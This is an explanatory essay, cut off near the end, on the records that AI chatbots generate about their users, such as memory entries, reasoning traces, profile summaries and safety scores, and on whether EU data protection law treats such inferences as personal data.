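# Who controls the data an AI model generates about its users

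## What data does a model produce about the person it is talking to?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and hundreds of millions of people use them, often to ask about health, money, work and family. The company behind a chatbot normally keeps a copy of each conversation. Its systems also produce new material about the user, including working notes, titles, memory files and scores. Some of this material contains claims that the user never made. A *generated record* is any record about a user that a model writes or computes, as opposed to what the user typed.

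In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, law professor Christakis (2026) compared the public policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and listed the kinds of data that arise when people use them. The list includes prompts, replies, uploaded files, voice recordings, and technical details such as IP addresses and timestamps. It also includes memory features, which may hold preferences the system has inferred, and safety signals such as flags and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories).

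### One message, seven records

In a hypothetical case, a user named Mara types to a chatbot, "I've been sick every morning for two weeks. Should I tell my employer?" She does not mention pregnancy. Before replying, the model writes "she is probably pregnant" in a working note. The system then adds "Mara is pregnant" to its memory of her. A classifier gives the conversation a low score for distress. Morning nausea has other causes, such as a new medicine or a stomach infection, but nobody has asked Mara about them.

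The working note is part of the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. Developers cannot switch this step off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. The trace can be much longer than the reply. OpenAI's guide for developers gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

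Neither company gives developers the raw text. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its recent models return no text by default. It also sends an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the developer's software must send back unchanged as the conversation continues. OpenAI does much the same when a developer has told it not to store responses. So as long as a business that builds an app on either service keeps the conversation, it may hold a passage about Mara that it cannot read. If OpenAI stores the responses itself, later requests can draw on the stored reasoning. Its GPT-5.6 models do this by default across a whole conversation, so a guess in the first trace can affect the fifth reply even though Mara never saw the guess.

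The *visible answer* comes from the same model and sits in Mara's chat history beside her question. It can also contain the guess. "Many people wait until about twelve weeks before telling an employer" doesn't include the word "pregnant", but it makes sense only if she is. Mara can read the answer, and strangers might too, since all five providers reserve the right to have people review conversations, as Christakis found. Deleting the chat removes it from her history at once. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of 30 days for removing it from the company's back-end systems, with longer periods for some chats, such as those its safety systems flag.

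A model often also writes the chat's *title*, usually a few words in a sidebar. Microsoft's *Chat sessions will have titles generated by large language models (LLM)* (2025) announced this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and noted that users could still rename or delete their sessions. On other services, a title the user has chosen may not last. In a single complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Dynamic chat renaming makes ChatGPT Projects unreliable for serious long-term professional work*, a user asked the company to stop replacing titles that people had chosen by hand. Anyone who glanced at Mara's screen at work could read the title "Pregnancy and your employer", which would normally last as long as the chat.

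A *memory entry* is a note that the system stores and feeds into later conversations. Claude saves such notes during a chat, sorted by topic, without waiting for the user to ask, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The user can view, edit or delete each topic in the settings, but deleting the conversation does not delete the note. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, and that OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

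Whether a real service would record Mara's pregnancy depends on its rules. Anthropic changed its rules in August 2026, and its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists health, religious beliefs, politics and several other subjects that Claude does not save unless the user switches them on. The entry about Mara should not exist under that default, so the example assumes a service without such a filter or a user who has turned it off. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. On Anthropic's business plans, an organization's account owners cannot open a member's individual memories, but administrators can export them along with the conversations. If Mara had asked her question from a work account with health topics switched on, her employer might have learned that she was pregnant before she decided whether to tell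 them.

Some services go beyond separate notes and compile a *profile summary*, a longer description of the user that draws on many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version is made. A background program goes through past chats and combines what it finds into an up-to-date description of the user. It also revises old statements as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The same method might change a statement that Mara is pregnant into one that she has a baby some months later, with no further evidence from her.

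OpenAI stores this material apart from the chats and lets users read a summary of it in their settings. The summary is high-level and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. The profile has no fixed expiry date because the system keeps rewriting it. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

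Classifiers produce the *safety score*, an estimate of whether a conversation or account breaks the rules or shows danger. This score can affect how the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to particular models. A high score might therefore have changed which model answered Mara. Her low score has no effect she would notice, but it is still a statement about her state of mind.

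OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes for use in later conversations. The notes concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but does not specify how long. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop this kind of safety use.

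Other programs usually read the scores and flags, and in serious cases the provider's staff do too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes an in-depth investigation stage for cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so it can still hold the scores five years after deleting the text. That rule would not apply to Mara's chat, which contains nothing to flag.

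ChatGPT uses a model to predict whether a user is under 18, and this *age estimate* applies to the whole account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the person is active, and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age. The system can still place a user who has stated an adult age in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

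Users can see the category in their account settings, but they cannot correct it directly. An adult whom the system has mistaken for a teenager has to send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. The estimate can change with each new prediction, but OpenAI stops making predictions once the user has verified their age.

### What stays inside the model

The model's computation may contain further guesses about the user that are never written down. As a model processes a message, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Servers normally discard these soon after the reply, apart from short-lived caches that speed up the next turn. To find out what the activations contain, researchers train *linear probes*, simple statistical classifiers that predict some fact about the user from these numbers alone.

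Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, with thousands of synthetic conversations. The probes identified the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies between 94% and 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a program with no language model, using only the words and short runs of letters in the conversations, did almost as well. It reached 98% for age, the same as the probes, and 92% for gender, compared with their 94%. The probes may therefore have picked up only wording, so their high accuracies cannot establish that the model forms a picture of its user, although it may still do so.

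Other results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues but not conclusive. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on the open models Gemma and Llama mostly did better than always naming the most common group, at least in some of the models' later layers. But always naming the most common group ignores wording, so wording could still explain the probes' better results. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that two models sometimes gave answers that depended on a user's age without mentioning it. It seems safe to conclude that information about a user is available inside the model and can affect a reply without appearing in it. It is still unclear whether that information amounts to a coherent picture of a person.

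### Provided, observed and inferred data

Privacy lawyers often sort personal data by how a company got them. *Provided data* are what people hand over, such as the words of Mara's message. *Observed data* are what a company records about people's behaviour, often without their noticing, such as the fact that she wrote at 6:40 in the morning from a phone. *Inferred data* are new information that someone derives from information already available, such as Mara's pregnancy. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) stress that the category depends on how the company got the data, not on what the data are about. A person's age is provided data if she states it, and inferred data if a company works it out from her date of birth.

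A generated record can blur these origins. The trace about Mara included the word "probably", but the memory entry is just "Mara is pregnant", as it would be if she had announced it. A later model cannot tell from that sentence alone that it began as a guess.

A single profile can mix facts the user stated, facts from the company's logs, and judgments about the user. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the summary it held on him, and he published extracts in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). The summary included his home town, which he had mentioned in several conversations, and the age of his account, 237 weeks, which OpenAI could read from its own logs. It presented judgments in the same flat tone as these facts, describing him as having "a particular fondness for pelicans" and classing 25% of his last 121 messages as "good interaction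 quality" and 7% as bad.

Custers and Vrabec warn that profiles built on inferred data may amplify earlier patterns and become self-fulfilling. If Mara's chatbot starts offering recipes that are safe in pregnancy, and she cooks them, her chat history will contain more conversations that seem to confirm the entry, so even a wrong entry would appear to have several sources.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the *data subject* is the identified or identifiable person the data relate to. The *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. Mara is the data subject, and the company that offers her a consumer chatbot will usually be the controller, though the roles can shift when an employer or another business supplies the service.

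### Four senses of control

Control over a record includes at least four powers: seeing it, changing it, deleting it and deciding how it is used. A person can have one without the others. Mara may be able to read her memory entry but not the full trace in which the guess first appeared. A ChatGPT user can see their age category but cannot edit it. To get it changed, they have to prove to a third party that it is wrong.

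Mara has to delete the chat and the entry separately. Deleting the chat leaves the entry in place, and if she deletes only the entry, a system that compiles memories from past conversations might derive the same claim from the chat again.

Being able to delete a record doesn't give a user control over how it is used. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the system less likely to bring up a subject, but it leaves the source in place. OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. Mara could find, correct and erase the sentence about her pregnancy and still have had no say in what her provider did with it before she erased it.

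## How much do these records reveal, and are they accurate?

Outsiders can examine only some of a provider's records about a user. ChatGPT's saved memories are the easiest to study because they appear in the history that users can download from OpenAI, and several research teams have asked users to donate those files. Commercial providers hide most reasoning traces, so researchers usually study those of open models, which anyone can download and run. Other researchers don't use providers' records and instead test how well a model can guess facts about people from their ordinary writing.

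### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under the GDPR. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total. ChatGPT had created 96% of these without a request from the user, which OpenAI states in its documentation that it can do.

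The 96% comes from a keyword search. The researchers counted a memory as requested only if the message before it contained a term such as "remember", "save" or "note that". A message like "from now on, answer me in French" plainly asks for something lasting, but it would not have counted. The true share of requested memories may therefore be higher than 4%, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests to change the finding that most memories were not requested.

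The researchers gave the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label each entry. It labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the more strictly protected kind that covers health, religion, politics and similar matters. Most of the special-category entries concerned health. Among participants with saved memories, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had health information stored.

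These shares are rough estimates. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. That is a lot of disagreement when one category covers only 7% of entries. The legal definition of personal data may also be broader than the one the model applied.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and here it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. But the category is very broad, covering any wish, plan, feeling, belief or piece of knowledge, and 73% of its entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences. The paper's examples include a user who has felt lonely despite having friends and family, and a user who has learned what a Gantt chart is.

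A larger sample gives a similar impression. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference (such as for short replies), a project or a fact about how the person works. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them.

Garimella counted 84 sensitive entries, 0.7% of the total, spread over 46 users. Twenty-three were medical records, some with drug names and doses. Two entries contained credentials copied word for word, including the username and password for a student's database. A further 703 memories identified somebody other than the user, such as a child, spouse or colleague, and more than a quarter of users had at least one. Mara's memory file might name her manager, who has never opened an account and has no reason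 to suspect the entry exists.

Individually harmless entries, such as a city, an employer and a spouse's first name, may together be enough to find someone. GPT-5 rated 83% of the users with three or more memories as being at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% as being at high risk. These ratings are only GPT-5's estimates, because nobody tried to identify the users. Garimella describes the work as a first pass that took a few hours and cost less than $10. GPT-5 also labelled each memory as stated or inferred, but Garimella did not publish the result, which would have been the most useful number for judging accuracy.

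Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries, also from 766 users. Both projects drew on donations from roughly 1,200 people in several of the same countries, so the samples probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings. They found that requests prompted 4.64% of entries, several times Garimella's figure. The search method evidently affects the result, but by either count the system wrote more than 95% of the entries unprompted.

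Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, but 62% of those were details such as age, gender or occupation, which their labelling model treated as context for a health question. Symptoms, stigmatized conditions and clinical identifiers made up 328 entries, less than 5% of the total. The model scored 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk.

The paper also argues that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures. Its numbers give this little support, since about 3.6% of memories scored as high or extreme risk, almost the same share as for whole conversations. The paper is more persuasive about how memory changes the wording of what users disclose. In one example, altered to protect the user, a question about a current illness became the statement that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The paper gives examples of such changes but doesn't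 count how often they occur. In Mara's case, two weeks of nausea could become a lasting description of her health and stay on file after she had recovered.

### Whether the entries are true

A memory can be wrong about a user because it misstates what they said, or because it accurately records a statement that was a joke, was about someone else or is no longer true.

Dash and colleagues tested only for misreporting. They found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Their summary describes this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what the user said. Word overlap is weaker evidence than that description suggests, because "Mara is pregnant" shares most of its words with "my sister is pregnant". The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one. When the researchers compared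 each memory with only the message that had triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

As a better test, they also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, so nearly a quarter went beyond what the user had said. For example, one user's request for "bands like Nirvana" led to the memory "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported.

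Human reviewers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some ratings were too low because the memory came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not access, so the true share of unsupported entries may be lower.

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which leaves ChatGPT less to record about the person asking. They tested two versions on about 36 questions. GPT-4o judged that the rewritten question revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for one version and in every case for the other. Human reviewers found the answers still useful about nine times in ten.

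The trial was small, and the judges compared only the wording of the questions, so it does not show that ChatGPT would have saved fewer memories. The approach also suits some questions better than others. Mara could ask when people usually tell an employer about an illness, but to find out why she feels sick, she has to describe her symptoms.

Usually only the person concerned can say whether a statement about them is true. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) therefore showed 18 regular ChatGPT users conclusions that a program had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions. They called 77% accurate and 7% neither accurate nor inaccurate, which leaves about 16% they considered wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the program took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. It gave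 another participant the wrong name, and in a third case it treated a single request as a habit.

These conclusions came from the researchers' own software, not from ChatGPT's records. The sample wasn't random, because participants picked half of the conclusions for standing out and the software picked the rest because they seemed sensitive. People can also be too ready to accept a vague description of themselves. The 16% suggests that such errors are common enough to matter, but it isn't an error rate for any real service.

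Willison mostly recognized himself in the profile summary that he got ChatGPT to print in 2025. It described his programming interests well, and he thought the details it kept were well chosen. The errors were in his account statistics, which should have been easy to get right. The summary listed him as active on two days in the last one day and on eight days in the last seven.

His account also shows that a correct record can interfere with what a user is trying to do. When he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, it added a sign with the name of his home town, which he had not requested. Another time, he was testing whether a model could work out where a photograph had been taken, and he had to start again when he realized that ChatGPT already had a record of where he lived. The account covers one user, and the model itself printed the profile, but it offers a rare look at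 a profile that draws on many conversations.

The three memory audits cover the older system of separate saved notes. OpenAI has since acknowledged that those notes tended to become outdated and eventually incorrect. In 2026, it began moving users to the background process that keeps rewriting a profile. OpenAI reports that the new system is much better at accounting for the passage of time. Its tests checked whether ChatGPT gave suitable answers, such as recommending restaurants near the user's home after a trip had ended. ChatGPT could pass such a test even if the profile contained false statements unrelated to the question.

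### What reasoning traces repeat

Users have no settings page where they can check a reasoning trace for mistakes. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 open models acting as personal assistants. In the main test, each prompt contained an invented person's profile with 26 details, such as name, age and health conditions. The model had to decide whether to share one of those details in a particular situation. For example, a doctor's office has a good reason to ask for a patient's age, but a restaurant taking a booking does not. Combining 20 profiles, eight situations and 26 details produced 4,160 prompts.

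The eight reasoning models had instructions to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details, but they almost never did. The model that followed this instruction best used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and the figure was close to half for six of the eight.

The researchers read 100 of the traces that contained private details and found that about three-quarters had simply repeated a single detail. For example, a model deciding whether to reveal someone's age would begin by writing the age down. Even if it then refused to share the age in its reply, the trace still contained it.

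More reasoning widened this gap. Lengthening three models' reasoning from 175 tokens to 1,050 made them about 10 percentage points better at keeping inappropriate details out of their answers, but made their traces about 12 points more likely to contain private data. Two of the three also became less useful because they withheld details they should have shared. On average, some of the models' reasoning also appeared in the visible answer in 5.6% of cases.

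A later paper, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), reports the same mismatch between reasoning and reply. In 3% to 49% of complete replies from open models, protected personal information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

These percentages can't be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude, because Green and colleagues used open models and invented people. The private details were also already in the prompt, so the results measure how often a model copies what it has been given. They don't measure how often a commercial model adds its own guess, as Mara's did when it wrote that she was probably pregnant. The results do give a reason to doubt that a model that keeps private details out of its answer also keeps them out of its reasoning trace.

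### How well models guess

Researchers were predicting age and gender from writing long before chatbots existed. In 2023, Staab and colleagues reframed such inference as a privacy risk of language models. According to *SPARC* (2026), they used 520 real Reddit profiles, hand-labelled for eight personal attributes, and showed that models could infer such facts without having memorized the text in training.

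Chat histories contain far more material than most Reddit profiles. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed every message that a filter flagged as containing a self-description. They then used an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model is right when it names a group with the share of that group's members it finds.

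| | Always naming the largest group | Simpler statistical program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Removing what people say about themselves does not make a chat history anonymous. For at least half of the users whose country or gender the model got right, it had settled on the answer within the first 5% of their messages. Language revealed some users' countries, since a user in this group who writes in Portuguese is very likely to be Brazilian. Age was much harder to infer, and the language model did only slightly better than the simpler program. In a smaller group of 212 Indian users, Llama scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for how people had voted in 2024. The GDPR treats both as special-category data.

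Error rates differed widely between groups, which the overall scores don't show. Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It also identified only about half of the Pakistani users, and often classified the others as American or British. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and repeatedly found the same stereotypes. The explanations cited technical questions as evidence that a user was male, fluent English as evidence that a user was American, and an interest in current technology as evidence that a user was young. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the mistakes here are consistent with the explanations.

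Llama 3.3 was no longer a leading model by the time of this study, and newer ones may do better. But if a service saved such guesses, its mistakes would fall mostly on people who don't fit the patterns the model learned, such as a woman who asks about Linux or a retired person who uses 3D software.

Personality is harder to verify than country or gender because there is no simple fact to check it against. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared people's scores on a standard personality questionnaire with scores a model derived from their chats. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even for extraversion, the chat-based scores account for only about a third of the variation in the questionnaire scores. That may be enough to describe differences across a large group, but it is weak evidence for a firm claim about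 one person.

More recent models differ greatly in how well they can match a text to its writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The models had to match each answer to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Random matching would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o did no better than chance, and usually attributed the teenager's rather formal answer to one of the adults.

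The task became much harder when Lee took away the three options and asked for each writer's age. Claude came within three years of the teenager's true age, or gave a range that included it, in 26% of trials. Gemini did best, at 33%, and the three weakest models scored 0%. A provider estimating a user's age faces a task closer to this open question, although it can use more than writing style.

Lee used only three texts and chose them because the writers' styles did not match their ages, so the study does not show how often models misjudge age in general. Its results on confidence are still useful. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88% and was right 23% of the time, while Claude reported 67% and was nearly always right. Five of the six models did not give better answers when they were more confident. A memory system that saved only its model's high-confidence guesses might therefore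 not save the correct ones.

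## Does European law treat an inference as personal data?

Mara never told the chatbot that she was pregnant, and she may not be. The note "Mara is pregnant" in her memory file is still almost certainly personal data under EU law, and the stricter rules for health data very likely apply to it. It is harder to say whether the chatbot's reasoning trace about her is personal data. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, suggest different answers for internal notes about a person, and both cases involved notes written by humans.

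If a record is not personal data, the GDPR does not require the company to have a legal ground for keeping it, store it securely or show it to the person it describes.

### The definition

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", meaning a human being rather than a company. The definition applies no matter who supplied the information. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU read "any information" to include opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to the person.

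According to that judgment, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A note that Mara is pregnant relates to her by its content. Information passes the purpose test if somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate a person or decide how to treat them. It passes the effect test if its use is likely to affect someone, even if the information is about something else. The EU's data protection authorities set out these tests in a joint opinion in 2007, and gave the example of a taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to a customer. The data describe cars, but the company could also use them to check whether its drivers are speeding, so the data relate to the drivers too.

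A record has to pass only one of these tests. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that once the content of information links it to a person, there is no need to analyze its purpose and effects. It also confirmed that courts should read the GDPR's definition of personal data in the same way as the one in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, so older cases about the directive remain relevant.

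Regulators have long assumed that inferences can fall within the definition of personal data. Matsumi (2025) notes in *The Concept of Generated Personal Data*, an early draft of a law article, that the regulators' guidelines on profiling list inferred data as one of four categories of personal data. The guidelines put *derived data*, which come from simple calculation, in a separate category. The number of days Mara used the chatbot last month would be derived data, while the estimate of her age, which rests on probabilities, would be inferred data. Both relate to her, so the distinction doesn't affect whether the GDPR applies.

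### An asylum file

The best argument against treating a reasoning trace as personal data comes from the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three people had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. In each case an official wrote an internal document called a minute, which explained the proposed decision, often to a colleague who had to approve it. A minute listed facts such as the applicant's name, nationality, religion and language. It also contained a legal analysis, which might discuss whether the official believed the applicant's story.

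The Dutch authorities refused YS a permit and gave permits to the other two without stating reasons. All three asked for their minutes. The immigration service had handed minutes over on request until July 2009, but it stopped because of the workload, because applicants often misunderstood the analysis, and because officials had started to write down less of their internal discussion. After that, it offered only a summary of the personal data in the document.

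The CJEU held that the facts about the applicants were personal data, including any that appeared in the legal analysis, but that the analysis was not "in itself" personal data. At most, it was information about how the authority had assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation. The court also noted that the right of access exists to let people check that the data about them are correct. An applicant can check a date of birth this way, but not a legal argument. Extending the right to the analysis would have given applicants a right to see government documents, which data protection law does not create.

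### A failed exam

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times. In 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate. The dispute reached the Irish Supreme Court, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

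The CJEU sided with Nowak, holding that his exam answers and any comments the examiner had written on them were his personal data. The content of such comments is the examiner's opinion of the candidate's performance, their purpose is to record that opinion, and they can affect whether the candidate gets into the profession. They also relate to the examiner, but the same information can be personal data about more than one person. It did not matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could identify the candidate from his number. The exam questions were not his personal data.

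The two judgments also reason differently. In *YS* the judges reasoned partly from the consequences, since a right to check and correct the text made little sense for a legal analysis. The Irish authorities made a similar argument against Nowak, but the CJEU held that the rights which follow from the classification cannot affect the classification itself. It added that excluding the comments would also remove every other protection, including the duty to keep them from outsiders. But it also explained why access made sense for exam comments, and it cited *YS* as a contrasting case without overruling it, so both judgments still stand.

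### Mara's reasoning trace

Suppose Mara's trace repeats her symptoms and includes the fact that morning nausea is common in early pregnancy. It continues with "she is probably pregnant", followed by the model's instruction not to diagnose users, and ends with a decision to give an answer that mentions when people usually tell their employers.

A provider that wanted to keep the trace outside the GDPR would compare it to the Dutch minute. Both are preparatory documents, not written for the person they concern, that apply general knowledge or rules to that person's situation and lead to a result the person receives. Mara cannot verify a step like "I should not diagnose", just as YS could not correct a legal argument. The provider could also repeat the immigration service's worry about candor and argue that developers who expect users to demand traces would have a reason to make them shorter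 and less informative. The CJEU never ruled on whether that worry could justify secrecy, because it had already decided that the legal analysis was not personal data.

Mara would compare the trace to an examiner's comments. "She is probably pregnant" is an assessment of her, and it shaped the answer she received. She can also check it, perhaps with a pregnancy test, so the main reason for excluding the legal analysis doesn't apply. A provider might answer that examiners write comments to evaluate candidates, whereas a model produces a trace to give a useful reply. The purposes do differ, but the content of the sentence is enough to link it to her.

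Mara's reading is stronger for every statement about her, and *YS* supports it, since the personal data inside the Dutch analysis remained personal data. The guess about her pregnancy is a claim about her body and has little in common with applying a legal rule. A guess in the trace that the model raised and then dropped, such as that she may have a stomach infection, is also information about Mara, much as a comment that an examiner crossed out would still be about the candidate.

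The provider has the better argument about the rest of the trace. "Morning nausea is common in early pregnancy" is general medical knowledge and resembles an exam question more than an exam comment. Steps that apply the provider's own policies resemble the Dutch legal analysis. The two cases therefore conflict less over the trace than they seem to. Mara has a strong claim to the sentences about her, but a doubtful one to the complete trace, including its connecting steps.

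In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person whose thinking they express. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* sums this up as "Opinions are inherently personal data". This rule links opinions to their authors. A trace has no human author, so Mara cannot rely on the rule and has to point to the information about her in the text.

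The comparison with an examiner's comments is easier to make for the other records:

| Record | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Examiner's comment for claims about Mara, legal analysis for policy steps | It mixes guesses about her with general knowledge and rules |
| Visible answer | Examiner's comment, though less clearly | The advice is general, but as a reply to her it shows what the model assumed |
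| Chat title | Examiner's comment | It sums up what she asked about |
| Memory entry | Examiner's comment | It makes a claim about her and affects later replies |
| Profile summary | Examiner's comment | It describes her and can evaluate her |
| Safety score | Examiner's comment | It works like a mark and can change how the system treats her |
| Age estimate | Examiner's comment | It places her in an age group and decides which version she gets |

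After the trace, the safety score is the most open to dispute of these. A provider could argue that the score only applies its usage policy to a conversation, as the Dutch official applied immigration law. That argument might work for a written explanation of why a policy doesn't cover Mara's question. It is weak for the score itself, because an exam mark also results from applying general rules to one person's work, and the judges readily linked the evaluation of Nowak's script to Nowak. The argument is even weaker for a distress score, because that score estimates Mara's state of mind.

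*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) finds the case law less favorable to users. It describes the legal status of inferences as heavily disputed and calls them "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights over them than over other data. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the CJEU has focused on the data used in an assessment and left people little control over the assessment itself. They propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the source data are an acceptable basis, that the inference is relevant to the purpose, and that the method is reliable. For them, the classification matters less than whether people have any say in how others see them. This is a fair warning that classifying an inference as personal data may give people little control over it, but it doesn't weaken the case that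 "Mara is pregnant" is personal data.

### Health, politics and other sensitive guesses

The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, which include data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call *OT*, the CJEU considered whether this category covers facts that nobody stated but that a reader could infer.

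Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The published details included the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often use that name to work out the sexual orientation of both people, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

The CJEU held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data. Its reasoning about health data is particularly relevant to Mara. The GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religion but "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that data need a more direct link to a person's health to count as health data. The court rejected this distinction. It noted that the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and that a narrower reading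 would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive information extra protection.

The chat title "Pregnancy and your employer" would therefore probably count as health data, even though it does not specify who is pregnant. The visible answer, which includes advice about waiting until twelve weeks, might also count. The *OT* reasoning is unnecessary for the memory entry, because the entry states the sensitive claim outright.

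It is less clear how indirect an inference can be and still make the underlying data special-category data. In the Lithuanian case, a person's sexual orientation could be deduced in one short step from their partner's name. In 2024 the CJEU went somewhat further and treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying them for somebody else. Language models can make much less direct inferences. Llama 3.3, for example, had some success in guessing Indian users' religion from their filtered chats. If the mere possibility of such a guess were enough, almost any long chat history would be special-category data, and the stricter rules would lose much of their purpose. Courts may eventually set a limit, but it would be hard to draw one that exempted a service that had already made and saved the guess.

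Austrian Post, the country's postal service, also sells address data to advertisers. From 2017 it used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic characteristics. In 2019 it emerged that the company had assigned party affinities to more than two million people, none of whom had told it how they voted. Austrian Post argued that the scores were marketing estimates based on group statistics, and so were not personal data about any individual.

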